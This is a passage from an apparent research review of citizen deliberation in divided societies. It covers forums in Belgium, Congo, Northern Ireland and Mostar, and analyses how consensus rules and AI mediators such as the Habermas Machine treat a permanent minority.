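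The G1000, a much larger event held a year later, had no such success. It gathered 704 people during a record 541 days without a new government. Participants spent a day discussing social security, the distribution of wealth and immigration, with trained moderators at their tables. Among the 478 whose answers the researchers analysed, the average feeling towards the other group went from 7.26 to 7.21, with 31.5 percent becoming warmer and 30.6 percent cooler. Caluwaerts and Reuchamps attribute the cooling to a tenser setting, with heavy media coverage and politicians openly divided over the event.

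They also conclude that sitting at a mixed table protected people from becoming more negative. But their regression table, as labelled, gives people at single-language tables lower odds of becoming more negative than people at mixed tables. Either the label or the conclusion is wrong, so the G1000 shouldn't count as support for mixed groups until someone establishes which.

### When discussion made people less tolerant

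Elizabeth Levy Paluck's *Is It Better Not to Talk?* (2010) reports the most worrying result, from a year-long experiment in eastern Congo with a radio soap opera about conflict between communities. In randomly chosen areas, a talk show followed the soap opera and encouraged listeners to discuss it and consider other people's points of view. Listeners elsewhere heard only the soap opera.

The talk show got people talking. But compared with people who heard only the soap opera, its listeners were less tolerant, thought more about grievances and were less willing to help members of groups they disliked. Paluck measured this willingness by giving people salt and asking whether they would donate some of it to such a group. The experiment shows that adding encouragement to talk made things worse, but not that the soap opera and talk show together were worse than no programme, because both sets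 of listeners heard the soap opera.

One explanation is that people discussed the programme mostly with family and neighbours from their own group, and like-minded discussion made their views more extreme. The first Belgian experiment gives this some support, since mixed groups warmed more to the other language group. But half a day of discussion among speakers of the same language didn't turn most participants against the other group. Six of the nine groups had speakers of only one language, yet only 11 of all 83 participants became more negative.

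The lack of a facilitator is another possible cause, but the moderators in that Belgian experiment did little more than open and close the discussion, and feelings still improved. The G1000's moderators were much more active, and the average didn't change. Good facilitation may still be necessary where people are angrier, but these results don't suggest that its absence is enough to explain the harm.

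The most plausible explanation involves the war. A person who tries to imagine the viewpoint of a group that has attacked their village may mostly remember the attack. Parents in Omagh had a practical subject and could hear reasons directly from the other side, whereas Congolese listeners had to imagine those reasons while the conflict continued. This is still a guess, because Paluck's experiment varied whether people heard the talk show but didn't separately vary whom they talked to or what they talked about. The war, the conversation partners and the subject could all have contributed.

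The Congo result raises a serious concern about online tools. Software that sends people questions about their enemies and leaves them to discuss the answers at home could resemble the talk show more than the day in Omagh.

Research in Colombia helps explain why discussion sometimes goes well and sometimes badly. The Colombian war divided people by ideology more than ethnicity, but former guerrillas and former paramilitaries had at least as much reason to distrust each other as most ethnic groups do. *Deliberation across Deeply Divided Societies* (2017), by Jürg Steiner and co-authors, analyses conversations among such ex-combatants about how to live together in peace, looking for moments when a discussion suddenly got better or worse. A personal story could improve a conversation by helping others understand an argument, but it could also derail the conversation. Asking people to "share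 experiences" therefore doesn't guarantee progress, because much depends on which experience someone shares and how the next person responds.

*There Is No Pill for Deliberation*, a 2016 article by Juan Ugarriza and Enzo Nussio, also draws on work with Colombian communities. Pow and Garry cite it as evidence that citizen deliberation has limited potential without certain conditions, such as basic trust between the groups. Trust was one of the main benefits of deliberation in Omagh, but if people need some trust before they can deliberate, deliberation will help least where trust is lowest.

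### Who turns up

Even a successful forum provides little evidence about deliberation in a divided society if the most polarized people don't attend. On 8 March 2023, 270 people from Northern Ireland joined an online town hall with four members of the UK Parliament to discuss the Good Friday Agreement. *Northern Ireland Good Friday Agreement Analysis* (Institute for Democratic Engagement & Accountability, 2023) reports that people who were neither unionist nor nationalist formed the largest group. Supporters of the cross-community Alliance Party made up 29 percent of the sample, though the party had won 13.5 percent of the vote in 2022. Supporters of Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, made up only 12 percent, though it had won 29 percent of the vote. Participants noticed that none of the MPs came from Sinn Féin, whose members refuse to take their seats at Westminster.

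The organisers weighted the opinion figures to match Northern Ireland's population, which in effect counts each Sinn Féin supporter more than twice. Weighting works if the Sinn Féin supporters who came think like those who didn't. This seems unlikely for an evening with a Westminster committee, since the nationalists who most object to Westminster had the most reason to stay away. The organisers also randomly assigned people to an invited group or a control group, but only 270 of about 500 invited people came. The published results mostly compare those 270 before and after the event, so the random assignment does little to correct for differences between those who came and those who stayed away.

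Three-quarters of participants said the town hall had a significant effect on their views, and about 30 percent said they respected people with different views more. Yet most stuck to their positions on power-sharing, and opinions on devolved government barely changed. Participants also ranked cross-community government as the least important of three priorities, behind stability and effectiveness, and were slightly more likely to do so after the discussion. People who are tired of the unionist and nationalist blocs may sincerely and quite easily agree that the blocs need fewer guarantees, but that isn't an agreement between unionists and nationalists.

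Quotas don't necessarily fix this. Recruiters for the 2019 constitutional forum set quotas for religious background, and 45 percent of participants came from Catholic backgrounds. But only 14 percent, or seven of the 49 people discussing a united Ireland, were nationalists, compared with about 20 percent of the population. Organisers who want to know whether nationalists accept a proposal need to recruit by political identity as well as by religion.

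Other forums had different gaps in participation. In Omagh, Catholics were less likely than Protestants to accept the invitation. About 70 percent of G1000 participants had higher education, compared with 28.5 percent of Belgians. The café organisers advertised through women's groups and local radio and asked participants to bring others, which was a sensible way to recruit people but unlikely to produce a representative sample. About 15 women came back for later cafés, which helped newcomers but made the groups even less typical. The AI-assisted People's Panel in Derry/Londonderry belongs to the same tradition of small forums, and AI can't be used to gather views from people who don't take part.

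Researchers also know little about what participants do after they leave. The Omagh follow-up lasted a month. An experiment in Iraq suggests that changes may not extend beyond the setting that produced them. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* reports that Christians randomly assigned to football teams with Muslims were more likely to train with Muslims six months later, but not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in Muslim-dominated Mosul or attend a mixed social event. Football isn't deliberation, but the players spent far longer together than the parents in Omagh did.

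### What officials did with the results

Mostar, a Bosnian city divided between Croats and Bosniaks, held no local elections between 2008 and 2020 because politicians couldn't agree on the electoral rules. In 2021, the Council of Europe helped the city run a citizens' assembly of about 40 residents selected by lottery. They discussed how to keep the city clean and maintain its public spaces, and sent recommendations to the city council, which adopted an action plan in response.

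This is a more direct link to authority than most of the forums in Northern Ireland had. The modest subject probably helped too, because politicians can promise cleaner streets without conceding anything about which group the city belongs to. The assembly shows that residents of a very divided city can produce proposals its council will take up, but the council might have responded differently to proposals about electoral rules or schools.

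The Omagh poll influenced policy more slowly. Newcastle University's *Informing Education Policy in Northern Ireland* reports that a ministerial advisory group cited it in 2013 as evidence that parents supported shared education. It also connects the poll to a plan for six schools of different denominations to share a former army barracks at Lisanelly, in Omagh. A senior official in the Catholic schools council said the poll "created a context in which Lisanelly could move forward". The university wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, so it had an incentive to find some. Still, the officials it interviewed were independent of the project, and the plan received planning permission in 2013.

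Organisers have found it harder to add such a link afterwards. The Northern Ireland Civic Initiative ran a forum on housing in 2024, partly to show what deliberation could do after years of interrupted government. *Northern Ireland Civic Initiative*, McDonough's evaluation for the Irish think tank TASC, recommends getting policymakers' support from the outset. Several interviewees said they would judge the forum's success by whether its recommendations could affect policy.

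Including politicians in deliberation has its own difficulties. At the first border café, the women were antagonistic towards local councillors. At later ones, Todd and colleagues seated the councillors at the small tables with everyone else, and the conversations became constructive. After the 2023 town hall, participants' trust in the parliamentary committee that hosted it roughly tripled. Their approval of Parliament as a whole rose by only about 5 percent, and most still disapproved of it.

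## How consensus-finding rules treat a permanent minority

Unlike the evenly split Belgian groups, most online dialogues take whoever turns up, so the software has to pick a winning statement from the votes of a large group and a small one. The rule it uses can determine whether a permanent minority loses again.

### Three ways to count the same votes

Take an invented country where 70 percent of people speak language A, 20 percent speak B and 10 percent speak C. A hundred people, in the same proportions, vote on three statements about schools:

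- The majority-framed statement is "Schools should teach in the national language and help children who struggle with it." The national language is A.
- The parity statement is "Every child should be able to learn in their own language."
- The anodyne statement is "Every child deserves a good education."

The approval figures, in percent, are invented too.

| Statement | A | B | C | Total approval | Average of the three groups | Lowest group |
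|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-framed | 95 | 20 | 40 | 74.5 | 51.7 | 20 |
| Parity | 60 | 85 | 70 | 66 | 71.7 | 60 |
| Anodyne | 97 | 95 | 96 | 96.5 | 96 | 95 |

Total approval multiplies each group's figure by the group's size and adds the results. For the majority-framed statement, that is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 74.5. The parity statement gets only 66, although most people in every group approve of it. Speakers of A alone contribute 66.5 to the majority-framed statement's total, so it would beat the parity statement even if every speaker of B or C rejected it.

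The equal-weight average counts each group as a third of the country, and the parity statement wins by 71.7 to 51.7. But strong support in two groups can still offset rejection in the third. A statement liked by everyone in A and C but only 20 percent of B would average 73.3 and beat the parity statement.

Max-min agreement doesn't allow this. Konya and colleagues define it as

$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G} a(s,G)$$

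where $a(s,G)$ is the share of group $G$ that agrees with statement $s$. The statement with the highest minimum wins. Parity scores 60 and the majority-framed statement 20, so the order under total approval is reversed. All three methods choose the anodyne statement if it is on the list.

An AI mediator can use any of these rules. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of rule as a transparent setting that designers could use to amplify minority voices. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with several rules, from weighing all participants equally to considering only the most dissatisfied one. The Habermas Machine itself uses a ranked vote.

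### When the majority votes as a bloc

The ranked vote uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time and counts how many people rank each above the other. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, for example, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory.

Approval figures don't show how people rank the statements, since someone can approve of all three and still have a favourite. Suppose 60 of the 70 A speakers rank the majority-framed statement first, the anodyne one second and parity last. The majority-framed statement then wins each head-to-head contest by at least 60 to 40, however the other 40 people rank the statements. Fifty-one people with the same ranking would be enough. The Schulze method therefore avoids the anodyne statement here, but only by choosing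 the majority's favourite.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, call the method "inherently majoritarian" and give a harsher example, in which a language model writes 99 neutral summaries that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method is designed to ignore duplicates, so the 99 count for no more than one, and the insulting summary wins if a slight majority prefers it.

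One proposal is to use the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition of voters can block a statement if the share of the pool of statements that its members all prefer to it is larger than the share of voters outside the coalition. A coalition of 30 percent of voters can therefore block a statement only if its members all prefer more than 70 percent of the pool to it. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

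In the schools example, suppose the other 40 people rank parity first and the majority-framed statement last. They then prefer two-thirds of the pool to the majority-framed statement, which is more than the 60 percent they need to block it. The 60 A speakers can block parity in the same way, leaving only the anodyne statement.

If the model then adds two rewordings of the majority-framed statement, the 60 A speakers will prefer three-fifths of the enlarged pool to the anodyne statement, so they can block that statement too. The other 40 can block at most the version of the majority-framed statement they like least. A proportional veto therefore gives a minority little protection if the model writes most of its drafts in the majority's terms. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

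They also tested voting rules on simulated Americans, with a language model playing 100 personas who ranked 100 statements. They applied each rule to a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured how far its winner was from the veto core of the full population, with zero as the best score. Across six topics, Schulze winners averaged between 0.003 and 0.011, and a rule built to find the core never averaged more than 0.0014. The difference is consistent but small. But these personas didn't vote in ethnic blocs. If 70 people elected a statement that the other 30 ranked last out of 100, it would score 0.29.

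Letting a model write the compromise worked fairly well for the mixed population but much worse when all the personas were conservatives. For the conservatives on abortion, statements by a GPT model given only the topic scored 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a statement picked at random (lower is better). Describing the voters to the model reduced the score to 0.11. The compromises the model wrote by default seem to have suited the general population better than the conservatives. An ethnic minority could have the same problem, but the experiment didn't test that.

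### Small tables and layers of tables

The experiments with the Habermas Machine used groups of up to five. If organisers fill tables of five at random in the invented country, B speakers are a majority at about 5.8 percent of them:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

A speakers are a majority at 84 percent of tables, and C speakers at 0.9 percent. About a third of the tables have no B speaker and 59 percent have no C speaker, and a draft cannot include a demand that nobody at the table made.

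Tessler and colleagues suggest including more people by merging small groups in layers, though they haven't tested the idea. A thousand residents would be split into 100 online groups of ten. The machine would find common ground within each group, then among the ten groups in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters.

Strict majority rule at every layer is the worst case for a permanent minority because each round of voting increases the majority's share. A speakers are 70 percent of the residents but hold a majority at about 85 percent of the tables. If each table adopts its majority's position, A's position has a majority in about 99 percent of the clusters and is almost certain to win the final merger. B speakers can expect to control fewer than one of the 100 tables.

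The Habermas Machine would probably do better than this because it drafts from everyone's opinions, so a lone B speaker may get a sentence into the table's text. If every layer kept each group's influence in proportion, B speakers would still have a fifth of the influence at the top. The actual result would depend on how much of that sentence remained after two more rounds of editing. Tessler and colleagues point out that participants could inspect the statements at each level, which would at least let B speakers see where their demand disappeared.

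Organisers could also seat people by language first. B speakers would then fill 20 tables and write their own texts. But the final merger would bring together seven A clusters, two B clusters and one C cluster, so A would still win a majority vote. Separate tables protect B only if the final merger gives the groups equal weight or requires each group's consent.

### The axis that Community Notes learns

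Organisers can't calculate max-min agreement if participants won't disclose their group. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social media platform X, infers the sides from the ratings. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

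The terms are as follows:

- $\mu$ is the general level of ratings on the platform.
- $i_u$ is how generous this rater tends to be.
- $i_n$ is how helpful the note seems to people regardless of viewpoint.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of the midpoint and negative when they are on opposite sides.

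Software finds the values that best predict the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the basic thresholds. A note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. X's full system adds further checks.

The model penalizes $i_u$ and $i_n$ five times as heavily as the positions. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) explains that, as a result, when support for a note follows a viewpoint, the model tends to attribute that support to the viewpoint axis rather than to the note's helpfulness. One more favourable rating from the note's own side can even lower $i_n$.

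How the rule treats a permanent minority depends on what the axis represents. If the axis separates A speakers from the others, it accounts for much of the support for the majority-framed statement, and the statement's helpfulness score falls. If it separates left-wing from right-wing A speakers, the statement appears to have support from opposing sides because both wings approve of it.

A rough calculation shows how a disagreement within the majority could determine the model's single axis. Suppose half the statements in a session divide everyone evenly into left and right, and the other half set A speakers against everyone else. The model fits the axis that explains the most squared disagreement. Ignoring the penalties, the even split produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units per statement, and the 70–30 language split produces 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the axis would follow left and right. For the axis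 to follow language instead, statements that divide people by language would have to be about a fifth more common than left–right ones. If C speakers sided with A, they would have to be more than 1.5 times as common.

In a divided society, ethnicity may well be the main divide the model finds in a general discussion, but probably not in a session that is mostly about hospitals and bus fares. Even when ethnicity is the main divide, B speakers who reject most statements because of their framing may look like strict raters, and the model will then attribute part of their rejection to temperament.

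Evidence from X is encouraging but inconclusive. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers 13 countries, including Israel and Spain, and finds that the learned axis matched the main political divide in each. However, the study compared the axis with left-right and anti-elite scales, not with ethnicity or language.

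A single axis can also miss a large disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Part of this axis may be regional or linguistic. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

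This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that people can block a note even when the model has no axis for their objection. But they do so by lowering the note's general score, which depends on how many people object. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that, once positions are fixed, every rater contributes equally to a note's score. Twenty B speakers who object along an axis the model lacks therefore add only 20 bad ratings out of 100. The paper also notes that the model treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes, so members of a minority who take part only occasionally may not register as a separate side.

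Small language groups may also have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million. These had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. X published the Greek notes less often than other notes, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings. They recommend recruiting more raters in these languages rather than lowering the threshold, because a coordinated group could take over a small community most easily.

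### Choosing several statements instead of one

Software for online consultations often selects a handful of participants' opinions to show to officials. A minority that couldn't win if only one opinion were selected might get one of five places. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers a guarantee for such selections called justified representation. If $n$ people choose $k$ opinions, then in every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve some opinion in common, at least one person must approve one of the selected opinions.

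With 100 people and five places on the slate, a group needs 20 people who agree to be guaranteed a place. C has ten members, so it is guaranteed nothing even if they all want the same thing. They would need a slate of ten, or of 15 if only seven members, and nobody else, agreed. B reaches the threshold only if all 20 of its members agree. The rule therefore allows a slate of five to omit a demand that only 17 people, all B speakers, support.

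A bland statement can also easily satisfy the guarantee. A slate made up of the anodyne statement and four versions of the majority-framed one passes, because about 96 people approve of the anodyne statement and so fewer than 20 can be left with nothing they like.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, describe a stricter version, balanced justified representation, that tries to prevent this. It assigns participants to the selected opinions in roughly equal groups, so one popular opinion can't represent everyone. The rule comes from work on generative social choice, in which a language model writes candidate statements and an algorithm uses people's actual or predicted preferences to assemble a representative slate. As Chooi and colleagues observe, such a slate can give minorities a guarantee without finding common ground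 within any single statement. It could include both the parity statement and the majority-framed one, which is useful in a report on public opinion but doesn't settle which school a ministry should build.

Hafid and colleagues compared several selection algorithms on American discussions about the right to protest, held on Remesh. They counted a person as unrepresented if that person approved of none of the selected opinions. On controversial questions, choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Max-min selection across political groups did better, but usually not as well as the methods based on justified representation. A new method, which combines balanced representation with a preference for differing opinions, did best when only two or three opinions could be selected. Max-min was still the best at finding an opinion that every group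 accepted.

The results were similar on data from a virtual British citizens' assembly. Neither test involved ethnic blocs, and one of the measures could hide poor representation of a permanent minority. The researchers used the median group to judge how well a slate represented the political groups, partly so that a single very badly served group wouldn't dominate the score. With five groups, one could have no representation at all without changing the median.

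### What max-min agreement costs

Max-min seems fairer to B than the other rules, but it often produces no result. If organisers in the invented country reject bland statements and require 70 percent approval in every group, both the parity statement and the majority-framed one fail, because too few people in A approve the first and too few in B approve the second.

Community Notes, which also requires agreement across a divide, often ends in deadlock. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that only 12 percent of notes calling a post misleading were rated helpful, and 85 percent never got a verdict. Around the 2024 US presidential election, the success rate was 6.9 percent for notes about the election and 14.7 percent for notes overall. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes.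 Users wrote fifty notes to correct it, and X published none of them. Raters will probably find it harder to agree on who owns a holy site than on a vote count that can be checked.

The result also depends on how organisers define the groups, which is as contentious in software as in power-sharing. Suppose 20 of the 70 A speakers belong to a hardline party, and only two of them approve of the parity statement, compared with 40 of the other 50 A speakers. Approval in A as a whole is still 60 percent. But if organisers count the hardliners as a separate group, the parity statement's minimum drops to 10 percent without anyone changing their mind, and the majority-framed statement beats it with 20 percent.

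Adding groups makes this problem worse. Konya and colleagues found that max-min across many categories, such as age, gender and religiosity, could exclude a statement that bridged the main conflict if the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup disliked it. They therefore also used the Community Notes method and kept statements that did well on either measure.

Finally, max-min gives small blocs a lot of power. One C speaker can change C's approval rate by ten points, whereas one A speaker changes A's by 1.4. If six of the seven C speakers who like the parity statement decide to reject it, perhaps in return for a favour, its lowest approval rate in any group falls from 60% to 10%, and six people out of a hundred have made the majority-framed statement win. Chance distorts the result in a similar way when a group has only ten members in the room.

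A veto that depends on group size reduces this power. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) considers an electorate in which the majority's favourite options are the ones that harm the minority most. Under a proportional veto, B could rule out about a fifth of the options and C about a tenth. This makes it harder for six people to extract concessions from everyone else, but C may face more harmful options than it can rule out.

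Rules can also influence how people vote. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that moderation by consensus pushes minority raters towards the majority's view, and recommends weighting raters by demonstrated reliability rather than by agreement. If a platform rewards people for agreeing with the outcome, high approval scores among the minority could be weak evidence of real approval.

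### When everyone agrees on very little

The bland statement wins under total approval, the equal-weight average and max-min because none of them measures content. Max-min may favour such statements more than total approval does, since the simplest way to raise a statement's max-min score is to remove whatever offends the least satisfied group. Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine seeking approval from very large groups might also produce short, bland statements, although those it wrote for small groups were informative.

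In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the trade-off between how representative a consensus statement is and how actionable it is. On their platform, AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users. They ran ten methods of producing a consensus statement on ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each statement represented the agents better than a simple baseline did, and rated its actionability from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The platform's usual method, in which agents write statements and a Schulze vote picks the winner, was the most representative, but the two judges rated its actionability at only 2.2 and 1.5. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

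The two judges disagreed about how much representation the specific statements gave up. One preferred them to the baseline for only 26 percent of agents, compared with 62 percent for the usual method's statements. The other judge's figures were 87 and 93 percent. No humans rated the statements, and the agents' opinions were already rather alike. It makes sense that specific proposals lose supporters, but this experiment is weak evidence of how many.

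Low and colleagues suggest rewriting a vague winning statement to be more specific. In a divided society, participants would need to vote again on the new version, because "Every child deserves a good education" could become "Every child deserves a good education in the national language", which is close to the statement that B speakers rejected. Organisers could also ask each group in advance what a proposal would require it to give up, and set aside proposals for which every group answers "nothing".

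### Reporting disagreement

Some systems, such as Polis, map disagreement instead of looking for a single statement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should find agreement among positions people wrote themselves rather than generate it. It also recommends showing participants how opinions are distributed, because people often misjudge what others think. It cites an experiment in which accurate charts of public opinion increased agreement between supporters of rival parties.

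A philosophical argument also supports this approach. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a machine that optimises for it may interfere with people's freedom to reason together.

For the invented country, a report of this kind would publish the whole table of approval figures, along with the reasons B speakers gave for rejecting the majority-framed statement. Readers could see that the statement had 74.5 percent approval overall but 80 percent disapproval among B speakers. The organisers would still have to choose which groups to report, and if they grouped participants by their votes, C might not appear as a group at all. The report would also leave the decision to a parliament in which A speakers have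 the majority.

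## Controlled experiments with AI mediators

A majority that votes as a bloc can control the elections inside the Habermas Machine. But the machine also takes every participant's opinion as input and revises its text after complaints, so we can't predict from theory alone how a minority would fare. Google DeepMind researchers tested the machine on British participants in 2023. Other teams have tested chatbots that prepare people for a discussion or guide them through it. A 2022 experiment in Afghanistan came closest to the conditions of a divided society.

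### From private opinions to a group statement

In caucus mediation, the mediator meets each party separately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. The Habermas Machine automates this method for groups of about five people, who spend roughly 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from those opinions.
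3. A second, smaller model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants vote again.
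7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The second model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. For each person, it gives statement $s$ a score $r_s$, and the gap between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer $s$ to another statement $t$:

$$P(s \text{ over } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_s - r_t)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.

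Tessler and colleagues credit the predicted rankings and simulated election with most of the machine's success in winning endorsement. Participants vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election, so if the model wrongly predicts what a minority such as B speakers wants, it may discard the draft they would have liked best before they see it.

### What changed in the British groups

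*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports experiments with 5,734 UK residents. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still agreed with the AI's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length.

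The human mediators were amateurs with a few minutes to write, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals. The machine also won by a fairly narrow margin. Its main practical advantage is probably that it writes a statement within seconds.

Agreement within the groups also rose. The researchers measured it by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a four-to-one split scored 60 points and a three-to-two split scored 20. The average score rose by about eight points. In groups of five, that is equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

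When 372 people in a separate experiment rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, their agreement stayed the same, so the statements seem to matter. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Caucus mediation may bring people together whoever or whatever writes the statements. If so, a society with trusted human mediators might get much the same benefit from them.

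The critiques also improved the statements. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one about two-thirds of the time. To check that they weren't just favouring the later text, the researchers had some revisions written without access to the critiques. Participants preferred the revisions that took the critiques into account.

### Majorities and minorities in the experiments

The researchers asked 155 people from outside the groups to judge the statements. These judges rated the machine's statements as better than the human mediators' at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's. They also thought the machine's statements were less likely than the mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion.

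To measure the minority's influence more directly, the researchers used software to convert every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They then placed each text on a line running from disagreement to agreement with the question. In simplified form, a group statement's position on that line is

$$p = w\,m + (1 - w)\,M$$

where $m$ is the average position of the minority's opinions, $M$ is the average position of the majority's, and $w$ is the minority's weight. Minorities made up 29 percent of group members on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29, exactly in proportion. After the critiques it rose to 0.36. If the minority is at −1 and the majority at 1, the first statement would be at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28. Complaining helped the minority, although the text stayed on the majority's side.

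This may be better than ordinary summarising achieves. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models' summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Yet participants' own opinions drifted towards the majority. The larger side grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the smaller side grew in 20 to 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that people moved further when more of the statements they saw leaned towards the majority.

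All these figures are for issue minorities, meaning people grouped by their answer to one question. A permanent minority would move towards the same group's position every time.

The method could also miss a permanent minority. If the question is about extra help with "the national language", a B speaker who approves of the help but mainly wants schools that teach in B counts as part of the majority. The machine could give every "no" its full weight and still leave out the demand for those schools.

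### Questions that people could discuss politely

The British participants discussed potentially divisive questions, but the researchers had removed many of the most provocative ones. A language model wrote 10,000 candidate questions, and the researchers kept about 5,500 after a review meant partly to minimise offensive comments. This was sensible for an experiment with strangers, but in a divided society the questions that most need an answer are often the most likely to provoke insults.

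The most demanding test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five questions, but views on Brexit did not change. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent.

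The asylum result counts against the idea that the machine works only on mild subjects. However, few participants can have been asylum seekers, so the group most affected by the question was mostly absent. Brexit is probably the better guide to a conflict in which both sides take part in the discussion and have settled loyalties.

The researchers acknowledge they don't know whether the findings would hold for other groups, but write that they have "no reason to believe" the results depend on the UK. They think the approach is likely to generalise, and list conflict resolution and diplomatic negotiations among its possible uses. The Brexit result and the screening of questions seem to justify more doubt than the researchers express.

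In a later, more cautious paper, Tessler and colleagues divide fairness into how the machine counts votes, how it predicts them and which statements it offers. Predictions may be less accurate for people who naturally write in non-standard English or another language. The machine would then cast the wrong votes on their behalf, and a fair count would not correct this. The original system avoided exact duplicates among its drafts but had no other way to make them represent a range of views. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and having the machine ask questions when it cannot confidently predict what someone wants.

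Tessler and colleagues also note that the machine relies on people being sincere. Participants who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it, perhaps by exaggerating their opinions. The researchers leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real, and whether they would trust the machine enough for it to survive a political fight.

### Whether writing a consensus counts as deliberation

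Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, thinks it does not. Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that deliberation requires people to deal with each other, and that they learn what their opponents care about through the friction the machine removes. The British study measured whether participants endorsed a text, but not whether they came to trust or respect the people who disagreed with them.

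The Habermas Machine experiments offer no result comparable to the rise in trust in Omagh, which is a serious gap for a divided society. Tessler and colleagues accept that caucus mediation may do little for trust and empathy, and that conflict resolution may need these more than an agreed document. However, anonymity may make people more candid, because nobody can judge them.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes a different objection. High approval can't tell us whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or whether the model found wording that nobody minded. Flechtner doesn't call the British result wrong, only "underdetermined", and proposes testing it with the Deliberative Reason Index. For this index, participants rate 20 to 40 considerations about an issue and rank several policies, before and after deliberating. For each pair of people, researchers calculate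 how closely their considerations match ($\rho_C$) and how closely their policy rankings match ($\rho_P$). They then average over all pairs:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |\rho_C - \rho_P|$$

An A speaker and a B speaker who disagree equally about the considerations and the policies, with both correlations at −0.4, get a perfect score of 1. If a compromise raised the correlation between their policy rankings to 0.5 but left their reasons as far apart as before, their score would fall to −0.8. The index would therefore detect an agreement that had no shared reasoning behind it. The index has a weakness in a divided society, because a list of considerations drawn mostly from the majority's newspapers would build in the majority's framing.

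The machine's designers have a reasonable reply to part of this criticism. A group statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and participants may endorse it because they think it describes the disagreement fairly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes going further by letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, up to three times a round, with a larger allowance for people from underrepresented clusters. The software would also trace each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution and checking whether the clause changes. The design has not yet been tested in a trial.

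### Experiments with newer models

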